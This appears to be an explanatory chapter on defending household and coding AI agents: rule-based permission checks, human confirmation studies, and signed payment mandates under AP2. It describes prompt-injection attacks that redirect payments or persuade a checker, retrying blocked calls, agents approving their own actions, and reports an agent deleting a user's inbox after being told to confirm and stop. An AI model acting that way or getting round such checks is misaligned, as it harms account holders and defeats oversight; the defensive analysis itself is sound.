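The household assistant's check can still miss what an action does, because "Click Continue" may accurately describe a click that starts a monthly subscription. The designer can't try the click in advance, but software can extract the total and the renewal terms from the checkout page and pass them to the check. That would catch an honest mistake, but a shop could still display false terms.

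### MetaPermit: a model describes the call and rules decide

In all the checks described so far, a model makes the final decision. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the model to answering five questions about each tool call, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision.

Suppose the account holder asks the assistant to repay her sister $60 for theatre tickets. While looking for the price in the mailbox, the assistant reads a planted message and proposes to send the $60 to an attacker's account. The model should answer as follows:

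| Question | Possible answers | Answer for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Is her goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk | High risk |
| Does the tool serve her goal? | Directly, as a necessary earlier step, as optional support, not at all | Directly |
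| Does her request justify the details of the call? | Yes, no | No |

The software then applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

1. Deny the call if the user did not ask for an action.
2. Deny it if her goal is incomprehensible.
3. Deny it if the tool does not serve her goal.
4. Deny it if her request does not justify the details.
5. Deny a high-risk call if her goal is ambiguous.
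6. Deny a high-risk call if the tool gives only optional support.
7. Allow any remaining low-risk call.
8. Allow a call if her goal is clear and the tool serves it directly or is a necessary earlier step.
9. Deny everything else, including calls for which the model's answers are unreadable.

The transfer to the attacker fails at rule 4. A transfer to her sister's account would pass at rule 8 without the account holder's confirmation, so someone designing an agent for household use would want to add confirmation as a third outcome. The rules are easy to inspect, and when a decision is wrong, the record shows which answer caused it.

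Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 attack cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with the same model acting as agent and checker. With Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 26.49% to zero, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 62.37% to 50.13%. With MiniMax-M2.7, attack success fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, or six cases. In all six, the attacker's text appeared only in the agent's private reasoning as it rejected the attack. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.5% of attacks still succeeded.

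Most of the drop in task completion was on AgentDyn, the harder of the two tests. Under attack, Qwen3-235B completed 45.11% of AgentDyn's shopping tasks without a defence and 9.33% with MetaPermit.

To find out whether the five questions help, Ma and colleagues also had the same models give a direct verdict on each call. In a sample of the attack cases, MetaPermit did better with both:

| Model | Attack success, MetaPermit and direct verdict | Tasks completed under attack, MetaPermit and direct verdict |
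|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0% and 0.25% | 29.25% and 12.75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.20% and 0.61% | 45.66% and 41.96% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the output format, which they describe as the only thing that changed. But MetaPermit's prompt also defines every possible answer and warns that tool results may contain planted instructions, while the direct check's prompt is a few sentences long and has no such warning. Better instructions might explain some of the gain.

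Fixed rules also made the decisions only slightly more consistent. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each on MiniMax-M2.7. MetaPermit reached the same decision every time for 21 of the queries, compared with 16 for the direct verdict. The full set of answers stayed the same for only three queries, so the rules absorbed some of the variation in the answers.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, MetaPermit's model receives the tool results, so text planted in those results can reach it. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving the model 95 malicious calls along with text that explained the rules and told it which answers to give. None of the calls passed, although the text changed the risk answer from high to low in about one case in six. With a sample of this size, the true success rate for such attacks could still be about 3%. A determined attacker would also keep revising the text to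 get past the defence, whereas Ma and colleagues used only one set of instructions.

### What the agent does after a block

Telling the agent why a call was denied helps it complete the user's task. In 70 attack cases chosen because MetaPermit had denied a call, agents completed 60% of the user's tasks when they received the reason, 53% when they learned only that the call had failed, and 50% when they received no message. Claude Code's classifier also gives the agent a reason, along with an instruction not to work around the block.

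Each new attempt is also another chance for the check to fail. If a harmful call had an independent 17% chance of passing each time, it would have a 43% chance of passing within three attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a check that detects a danger once will often detect it again. But the unstable verdicts in Ma and colleagues' test suggest that repeating a call can sometimes get it through. Software can prevent the simplest retries by storing each blocked call and refusing an identical one.

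Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user after three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session. If nobody is available to ask during an unattended run, it refuses the call but lets the agent continue with other work. For an unattended household assistant, it would be safer to stop the task and leave the account holder a message.

### Matching the check to the grade of the action

Claude Code already varies the strictness of its checks, from the easy tiers that skip the classifier to the hard denies. A user can tighten this with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, including those that her own allow rules would let through. The household assistant could use a similar scale:

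| Grade and example | Model-based check | What follows an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Low: search the mailbox or write a draft | Skip | Nothing, since no check runs |
| Low, but with an outside effect: open an unfamiliar recipe page | Fast check only | The assistant tries another page |
| Moderate: reorder the dishwasher tablets | Fast check, with full reasoning if it objects | The assistant receives the reason and changes its plan |
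| High: buy a gift card for a new address | Fast check and full reasoning every time | Software asks the account holder if either objects |
| Severe: transfer savings to an unfamiliar account | Never approve | Only a separate process outside the assistant can authorise it |

The rows for moderate and high actions use the same two stages but combine them differently. An order for tablets stops only if both stages flag it, which keeps false alarms rare. A gift card purchase stops if either stage flags it. The miss rate is then at most that of the first stage alone, 6.6% on Anthropic's overeager actions, but the false-alarm rate is at least the first stage's 8.5%. An account holder who makes four such purchases a month can expect about four unnecessary questions a year from the first stage, assuming that rates measured on code also apply to shopping, which is untested.

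No model should be able to approve a severe action. Even the 5.7% miss rate on synthetic leaks would be far too high to protect the family's savings. Ordinary software or the account's own permissions should enforce the limit on such actions.

The designer also has to decide what happens when a check returns no usable answer. Claude Code denies the call if its classifier returns no usable verdict, and MetaPermit does the same if the answer is unreadable. For the household assistant, an outage would then delay the tablets, but searches and drafts could continue because they don't need the check.

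## When to ask the user, and why people approve too much

A confirmation requires the user to approve a stated action before it happens, which lets the system draw on what only she knows. A second model can detect that a gift card is going to an unfamiliar address, but only she knows that the address belongs to her nephew, whose birthday is on Friday. A confirmation also lets her extend the assistant's authority. If the assistant proposes a warranty for the refrigerator and she approves it, she authorises a purchase that she never requested.

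Asking the user works only if she reads the question. If she approves a theft without reading, the other checks may let it through because they treat her approval as consent.

### What makes Chrome stop and ask

Chrome's agent asks the user to confirm several kinds of action, which Parker describes as follows:

| What the agent is about to do | How Chrome decides to ask |
|---|---|
| Open a sensitive site, such as one for banking or personal medical information | Fixed rule: software compares the site with a list |
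| Sign in to a site through Google Password Manager | Chrome always asks, but Parker doesn't specify what kind of check detects the sign-in |
| Complete a purchase or payment, send a message or do something else consequential | A model's judgement: the agent tries to recognise the moment and pause |

The fixed list is predictable, but it may not include a small clinic's website. A model can recognise a checkout page that nobody listed, but it can also overlook a "Continue" button that starts a subscription. Chrome has little choice but to rely on a model to spot purchases, because a purchase on a web page is a click like any other. If a household assistant has its own payment tool, ordinary software can ask the user for approval whenever the model calls that tool.

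Telling the agent to ask first is much less reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Anthropic sets different limits for its own browser agent, now called Claude in Chrome. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. The guide prohibits the agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting anything, so the user has to do those things herself.

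### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording.

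The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to people doing their own work. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and someone about to lose her own photographs might read more carefully. But the testers also knew about the evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual.

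The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The comparison also doesn't cover an expert who reads each command closely. Still, it is strong evidence against relying on routine clicking.

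Anthropic found a smaller difference in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so these percentages don't measure how common such harm is overall.

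### What independent studies add

Yan's experiment was independent of the AI companies. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated household assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

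One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
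| A model, then the user | 10 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action in Yan's study did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the two figures are compatible. Yan's session took about 11 minutes, the prompts were easy to read, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A developer, by contrast, may answer dozens of prompts about harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

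Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. When people decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because neither was part of the task, but a traveller might be glad of the call. The approval rate therefore overstates how often people made a mistake.

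The model in the second group flagged all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved nearly half of them. A designer who sends every suspicious action to the user can't count the model's detections as harm prevented.

Writing rules in advance helped least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan can't tell why. Participants may have felt protected by their rules, or the result may reflect how they were recruited, since recruitment for this group continued after random assignment ended. The few "never" rules did work, automatically blocking 31 actions.

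Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by heavy users, who may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

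The developers described their own habits, but people are bad at reporting their own lapses of attention. In interviews with 12 people and observations of their everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that oversight often lapsed without the user noticing. Reminding people to read carefully is therefore a weak remedy, since those who need the reminder may think they already read carefully.

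### Asking less often, and about whole plans

Asking more questions can make an agent less safe if the user runs out of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred, and argues that the second can have the worse outcome. Suppose the first guard asks about only half of the dangerous actions, but the user reads the questions and stops 60% of the dangerous actions they describe, which prevents 30% of the harm. If the second guard asks about everything and a tired user stops 5% of the dangerous actions, it prevents only 5% of the harm.

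Choosing which five actions to ask about is difficult. In the same paper, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The same deletion can be routine for one person and disastrous for another, so users need some control over the threshold for asking.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts approved slightly more overreach than people who saw eighteen. Both numbers may be too small for fatigue to matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will read prompts just because there are fewer of them.

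An agent can also ask less often by having the user approve a plan once, before work starts, instead of approving each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people think harder when the question covers a meaningful piece of work.

But the two rates don't measure how well people detect danger. Most single commands are safe, so approving 97% of them could be close to correct. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's option for declining a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. The people who ask for plans may also be more careful, or working on larger tasks. To find out whether plans improve safety, someone would have to hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people catch it, as Anthropic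 did with commands.

Plans also tend to give people more information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes contain much more. Better prompts for single actions might close some of the gap.

It is still useful to ask users about plans, because a plan can reveal a misunderstanding before any work begins. A single command may look reasonable even when the whole approach is wrong. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

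Approval of a plan can't cover what the agent learns later. Suppose the account holder approves "read the school's letter, fill in the trip form and pay the $45 fee". If a planted message in the mailbox changes the bank details, her earlier approval doesn't protect her. Software should turn the plan into limits, such as one payment of at most $45 to the school's saved account, and ask again if the agent needs to exceed them. A confirmation just before the payment would also show her the actual recipient.

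People may prefer this mixture anyway. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. Their preference isn't evidence of safety, but people are more likely to leave a safeguard on if they like it.

### What the question should contain

Many approval prompts don't give the user enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One example is "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation command but runs whatever code the file contains.

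For the gift card, the household assistant's software could ask, "Buy a $90 gift card and email the code to this address? You have never written to it. You can't get the money back once the code is sent." The question includes the amount, the recipient, the data that will be sent and whether she can undo the action. It leaves out the tool's name, which would mean nothing to her.

Ordinary software should write the approval question from the tool call. If the agent writes it, an attacker who controls the agent can have it write "Pay the plumber $140" while the call sends the money to the attacker's account. The software must also carry out exactly the call the user approved. If the amount or recipient changes afterwards, the approval should lapse.

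The agent must not be able to approve its own actions. A browser agent could click an "Approve" button on a web page, so the button should be in a window the agent can't control. Claude Code has a similar problem because its agent can run commands on the computer where its own interface is open. Its classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to that interface, but a fixed barrier would be stronger.

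It should also be hard to approve by accident. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab usually switches between permission modes, but when a plan is awaiting approval, the same keys approve it.

The answers a user can choose from matter as much as the question. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the account holder declines to buy the refrigerator from one shop, the answer should indicate whether the assistant should look for another shop or stop trying to buy it. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't turn five quick approvals into a standing permission.

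### Fingerprints, handovers and delays

The system should require step-up authentication for the most harmful actions the assistant may propose, because a button is too easy to press. When the assistant proposes a payment to a new account, the account holder's phone could show the recipient and amount and require her fingerprint. The fingerprint unlocks a cryptographic key in the phone, which signs those details, and the payment tool rejects any payment that doesn't match the signature. An agent that controls the browser can't produce the signature, and neither can a visitor who picks up the family tablet. Some countries' laws already require strong authentication for many electronic payments.

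A fingerprint proves who approved the payment, but not that the user read the screen. If the assistant required one for every box of dishwasher tablets, she would soon touch the sensor as automatically as she clicks a button. Fingerprints are better reserved for new payees, large sums and changes to the account's security settings.

The agent can also leave the last step to the user. Parker shows Chrome's agent filling a basket with T-shirts, stopping at the payment page and offering a "Take over task" button. The user then sees the current total and terms on the shop's own page, and the agent never completes the payment. This takes her a minute or so per purchase. It doesn't protect her from a fraudulent shop, and she may still pay without checking what the agent put in the basket.

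A delay helps when the user approves too quickly or isn't there. The software could hold an email to a new address for ten minutes, or a large transfer until the next morning, so that she can cancel it before it becomes irreversible. The notice has to reach her somewhere the assistant can't delete it, so the family mailbox won't do. A ten-minute delay is also useless if she doesn't look at her phone for three hours. If she doesn't respond, the software should cancel severe actions.

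### Automated review as the default

Anthropic has concluded that most people should answer far fewer questions. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans on August 14. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes this. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

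The argument for the change is that people had already stopped reviewing. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The change also suits Anthropic's business. In *Running auto mode in production*, a company article about customers, Vorwerck (2026) says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

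Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. Its guide for Claude in Chrome advises users to stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Yet the newer version of that product's side panel uses automatic approval by default. OpenAI was more cautious at one point and withheld its own auto mode from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6, according to Hall, an editor at the technology site 9to5Mac.

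Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article make the same exceptions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples don't show how common these exceptions are.

The default and the advice are compatible if people recognise a high-stakes task and change modes before starting it. Wu and colleagues' survey gives reason to doubt they will. For six of the seven types of action surveyed, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

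Having software recognise those tasks would be safer. In Claude Code, a user or an administrator can write an "ask" rule for a particular command, and the program stops for approval even in auto mode. The household assistant could send routine orders to the classifier and always ask the account holder before paying someone new. She would see perhaps a few such questions a month, and she wouldn't have to remember to switch anything on.

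## Authorising payments when the user is present or away

A confirmation only works when the user is there to answer it. If the account holder wants the household assistant to buy a pair of shoes as soon as the price falls, she may be asleep when it does. She can sign a mandate in advance, which is a digital record of what the assistant may buy or pay. The shop and her payment provider can then check the purchase against the limits she signed instead of relying on the assistant's account of them.

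Online payments need such a record because they were designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which now describes version 0.2, assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection. It therefore treats every language model involved in a purchase, including the user's own agent, as a potential attacker. For this reason, the protocol relies on signatures and on checks by ordinary software.

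### Roles and mandates

AP2 divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

| Role | What it does | In the household example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase | The assistant |
| Merchant | Sets the price, signs the final checkout and fulfils the order | The shoe shop |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment details and releases them for an approved purchase | Her digital wallet |
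| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the shop | The shop's payment company |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is approving and obtains her consent | A confirmation screen on her phone |

The card network and the card's issuer, usually the user's bank, also handle the payment, but AP2 doesn't change their part in it. A language model can run any of the five roles except the trusted surface, which must be ordinary software. Ordinary software must also carry out every check, even in a role that a model otherwise runs.

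One company may play several roles. If the assistant's developer also provides the wallet and the confirmation screen, setup is simpler, but a single fault at that company could undermine several checks at once.

Each purchase uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy what is in the basket. The Payment Mandate proves to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor that the agent may pay for it. A mandate is open while it contains limits for a future purchase, and closed once it refers to one finished basket. Papers on version 0.1 use the older names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

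| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The acceptable items and shops | This basket from this shop |
| Payment Mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, card and dates | This amount to this shop from this card |

The price cap is in the Payment Mandate, so the shop can't learn from the Checkout Mandate how much the user is willing to pay. A shop that processes its own payments receives the cap, but only after it has signed a price.

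### A purchase the user approves on screen

Suppose the account holder asks for running shoes while she has her phone in her hand, and the assistant finds a pair for $90. The purchase then goes through these steps:

| Step | Who signs | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant fills a basket and goes to the checkout | The shop signs the final checkout | Nobody yet |
| 2. The assistant selects a card from her wallet and drafts both closed mandates | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
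| 3. The trusted surface shows her the purchase, and she approves it with her fingerprint | The trusted surface signs both mandates with her key | The trusted surface verifies that it is her |
| 4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet | Nobody | The wallet, sometimes with the card network, verifies the mandate and issues a payment token |
| 5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop | Nobody | The shop compares the mandate with its current basket |
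| 6. The shop starts the payment | The processor signs a payment receipt and the shop signs a checkout receipt | The processor verifies the Payment Mandate and its link to the checkout |

The link in the last step is a hash, a short string that software computes from the signed checkout. Any change to the checkout produces a different hash. Both mandates contain the same hash, so if the shop raises the price to $98 after she approves, its new checkout won't match her mandate and the shop must reject the order. For the same reason, a thief who copies her Payment Mandate can't use it to buy a television.

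Shops and wallets also need a reason to trust the key that signed the mandates. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential and vouches for the screen where she approves purchases. She can use this credential with many agents. In the second, the agent's developer holds the signing key and has to keep it out of the agent's reach. This is simpler for the user, but each shop and wallet has to decide which developers to trust.

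AP2's documentation acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job for a purchase like this one. The user can see the shop's price and approve it there, as she does when Chrome's agent hands over the payment page. Mandates are more useful when she is away.

### A purchase the user signs for in advance

Now suppose the shoes cost $120, and the account holder tells the assistant to buy them when the price drops below $100. She signs her limits in the evening and stops thinking about shoes. The purchase has two halves, possibly weeks apart:

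1. The assistant repeats back what it thinks she wants, and drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows her both drafts. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with her key. Each mandate also contains the assistant's public key, so nobody else can use it.
3. Nine days later, the price falls to $95. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop signs the final checkout.
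4. The assistant drafts the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The wallet receives both Payment Mandates, open and closed. It verifies the signatures, checks that $95 and the shop are within her limits, and issues a payment token.
6. The shop receives both Checkout Mandates. It verifies that they match its checkout and that she allowed this item from this shop.
7. The payment processor repeats the check on the Payment Mandates, and she and the other parties have signed receipts as evidence.

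The user signs the limits, and the assistant signs the purchase. The wallet and the shop must check the purchase against the limits, because a deceived assistant can still produce a valid signature.

AP2 includes the maximum in the permitted range, so her "below $100" has to become a limit of $99.99. The limit also applies to the whole payment. If the shoes cost $95 and delivery costs $8, the wallet should refuse the purchase, although she may have been thinking only of the price of the shoes. The trusted surface should therefore show her that the limit includes delivery and tax.

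Confusing cents with dollars could also cause errors. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its example of a total budget seems to be in dollars too. If one program writes 10,000 for $100 and another reads the number as dollars, the cap becomes $10,000. A designer should test for this with a purchase just above the intended cap.

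An open Checkout Mandate can restrict the items and the shops, but version 0.2 defines no standard limit on the delivery date or the return policy. The price may have dropped to $95 because the shop put the shoes in a final sale. By the grades used earlier, that would turn a purchase the user could mostly undo into a lasting loss. Developers can define new limits, but a shop or wallet that doesn't recognise one has to treat it as failed. A new limit therefore protects her only at shops that support it and blocks her purchases everywhere else.

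AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour, but a price watch may need one that lasts several weeks. The assistant should therefore give the user a list of active mandates and notify her when it uses one.

Her limit of one pair is weaker than the price cap. AP2 forbids the shopping agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Ordinary software is supposed to enforce this, since a deceived model might try to buy from several shops at once. The wallet, card network and payment processor may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. A designer should choose a wallet that rejects them, so that the limit doesn't depend on the agent's own software.

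For repeated purchases, the user can set a frequency, a maximum number and a total budget. She could allow the $18 dishwasher tablets once a month, up to 12 times, with a budget of $220. The wallet must keep a record of what it has already approved, like the running totals discussed earlier.

### When the shop or issuer can call the user back

Even when the user is away, the shop can require her to return and confirm if it isn't sure it can meet her request, for instance because she described the shoes without naming a specific product. If the shop or the wallet can't determine whether the purchase satisfies one of her limits, it can return an error, and the trusted surface then prompts her to approve the finished basket as if she had been present all along.

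The issuer, the wallet or the shop can also challenge a payment. They can use 3-D Secure, the card industry's existing system for an extra identity check during an online purchase. The user has to answer on a trusted surface such as her banking app, so the assistant can't answer for her.

An issuer can challenge the $90 purchase too, but the account holder has her phone in her hand and can respond in seconds. If a challenge comes at three in the morning, the sale may end before she wakes up. The designer has to decide what the assistant does in the meantime. Letting the purchase lapse is safest, because missing a discount harms her much less than having an assistant that looks for a way around the challenge.

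### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves that someone used the right key to approve particular contents and that nobody has changed them since. It can't prove that the assistant chose well when it filled the basket, or that the user read the screen before approving, which many people don't do.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested the choice of product that the signature authorises. They built a shopping system on version 0.1 with four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They ran ten trials without an attack and ten with hostile text in a product description. The attacker's product never came first in the ordinary trials but came first in all ten attacked ones, and the mandates were valid every time. In six of the attacked trials, the ranking plainly contradicted what the user had asked for.

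In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' details from the agents and succeeded twice. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and newer models may do better or worse. The finding about ranking is firmer, but it also comes from one model, one request and attacks the researchers wrote by hand.

The two gaps need different controls. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering outside text before it reaches the model, and having software outside the model check each request for personal data against the user's verified identity. They tested neither remedy. The identity check is more dependable because a wallet that releases only the logged-in user's records doesn't need to detect an attack.

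A precise request helps more with the problem of ranking than a signature does. If the account holder names one model of shoe, her open mandate can list that item alone, and a shop gains little by promoting another. If she asks for "good running shoes under $100", the assistant has to choose the acceptable items, and she may sign whatever list it proposes. According to AP2's documentation, her limits still bound the damage. They do cap what she spends, but she could still end up with poorly made shoes for $99.

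### Gaps in version 0.2 and the controls that close them

The limits can also be wrong. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 0.2, which added purchases for absent users and stronger defences against the reuse of signed mandates. In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50, but the mandate she signed allowed $80 and did not restrict who could receive the payment. The agent then approved an $80 purchase, and every signature was valid.

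Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats, eight of which they rate as high in at least one type of system. Most of the eight concern software around the mandates:

| Gap | Control |
|---|---|
| An update loosens the instructions of the model that compares a mandate with the user's request | Approve and record every change to the instructions, and have a fixed rule decide when to ask the user |
| The agent accepts a shop's text as a reason to widen the user's limits | Track where text came from, and never let a shop's text raise a cap or remove a restriction |
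| A tool's result puts a wrong limit into the mandate or leaves one out | Have the trusted surface show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee limit and reject anything beyond the user's request |
| Two tool servers offer tools with confusingly similar names | Tie each tool to the one server allowed to answer |
| The wallet judges a caller by its connection, without checking its role | Require a signed identity, role and transaction number with each call |
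| A provider that serves many shops mixes up their records | Label each record with its shop and refuse requests from any other |
| The agent accepts a near match for the protocol's identifier and falls back to an older version | Require an exact match, and stop the purchase otherwise |
| The agent supplies the data that others use to judge the risk of fraud | Accept only signed risk data from an authorised source, such as the trusted surface |

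For the household assistant, the third control matters most. If the trusted surface has its own copy of the account holder's words, "below $100", it can refuse to sign a mandate for $150. If it receives only the assistant's draft, it can show her the amount but can't check it against her limit. The designer should therefore have her type or confirm the maximum on the trusted surface.

The last gap comes from a difference between the specification and the code. In AP2's documentation, the trusted surface collects risk data and places it in the signed Payment Mandate. Aviv and colleagues report that in Google's reference code, the shopping agent fills in this data and can change it, and nobody verifies where it came from. Developers who copy the reference code may therefore introduce the same gap into their own systems.

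The ratings are less precise than they look. Each score is the average of a standard severity score and a score for how much the agent's autonomy adds to the danger, reduced by 3% because the attacks were demonstrations. Hostile text that reaches the agent before signing scores 7.2, just above the threshold of 7 for a high rating. Reusing a signed mandate scores 6.3 or 6.7, depending on how many agents are involved, which is close enough to the threshold that a designer shouldn't ignore it. Eight outside experts applied the same method to 25 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original band. This suggests that people can apply the method consistently, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would happen.

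Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to examine, so they built their own. Their results show that the gaps can exist, but not how many real shops or wallets would have them. They also wrote a scanner that looks for the gaps in a developer's code. In its fullest configuration, it found 14 of 18 weaknesses in their system. They leave its rate of false alarms on real systems to future work, and a clean scan would be weak evidence of safety.

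### The other payment standards

Work on the AP2 specification has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where it continues in two working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which also creates a signed record of what the user authorised, is at the FIDO Alliance too. Having both at the same body could save shops from supporting two incompatible kinds of mandate, but the members still have to agree on one.

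Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, helps a shop distinguish an approved shopping agent from other automated visitors. AP2 leaves that task to the software that shops and agents use to communicate, so the two protocols can work together. However, recognising an agent doesn't establish what its user allowed, and a planted message can still mislead an approved agent.

EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards and 3-D Secure, is also working on a framework for agent payments. The efforts already overlap, as one example in AP2's documentation uses a digital payment credential with an EMVCo identifier. Anyone designing a payment tool now should keep the mandate format separate from the rest of the system, because version 0.2 is unlikely to be the last.

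### Strong customer authentication in EU law

European payment law already applies stricter checks to riskier payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out these rules for strong customer authentication, which means proving who the payer is with at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

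For an online payment, the authentication produces a code that works once and only for one amount and one payee. The provider has to show the payer the amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Lawyers call this dynamic linking. A closed Payment Mandate works similarly, but it also ties the payment to a particular basket.

Asking for two proofs every time would be tiresome, so providers may skip them in certain cases:

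| Exemption | Main conditions | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | The payment is €30 or less, and earlier online payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five | A box of tablets for €18 |
| Trusted payee | The payer authenticated herself when she put the payee on her list | A payment to the school |
| Recurring payment | The amount and payee stay the same, and she authenticated herself at the start | A fixed monthly subscription |
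| Risk analysis | The provider has a low fraud rate, the amount is within the limit for that rate, and no warning signs appear | An order from a shop she often uses |

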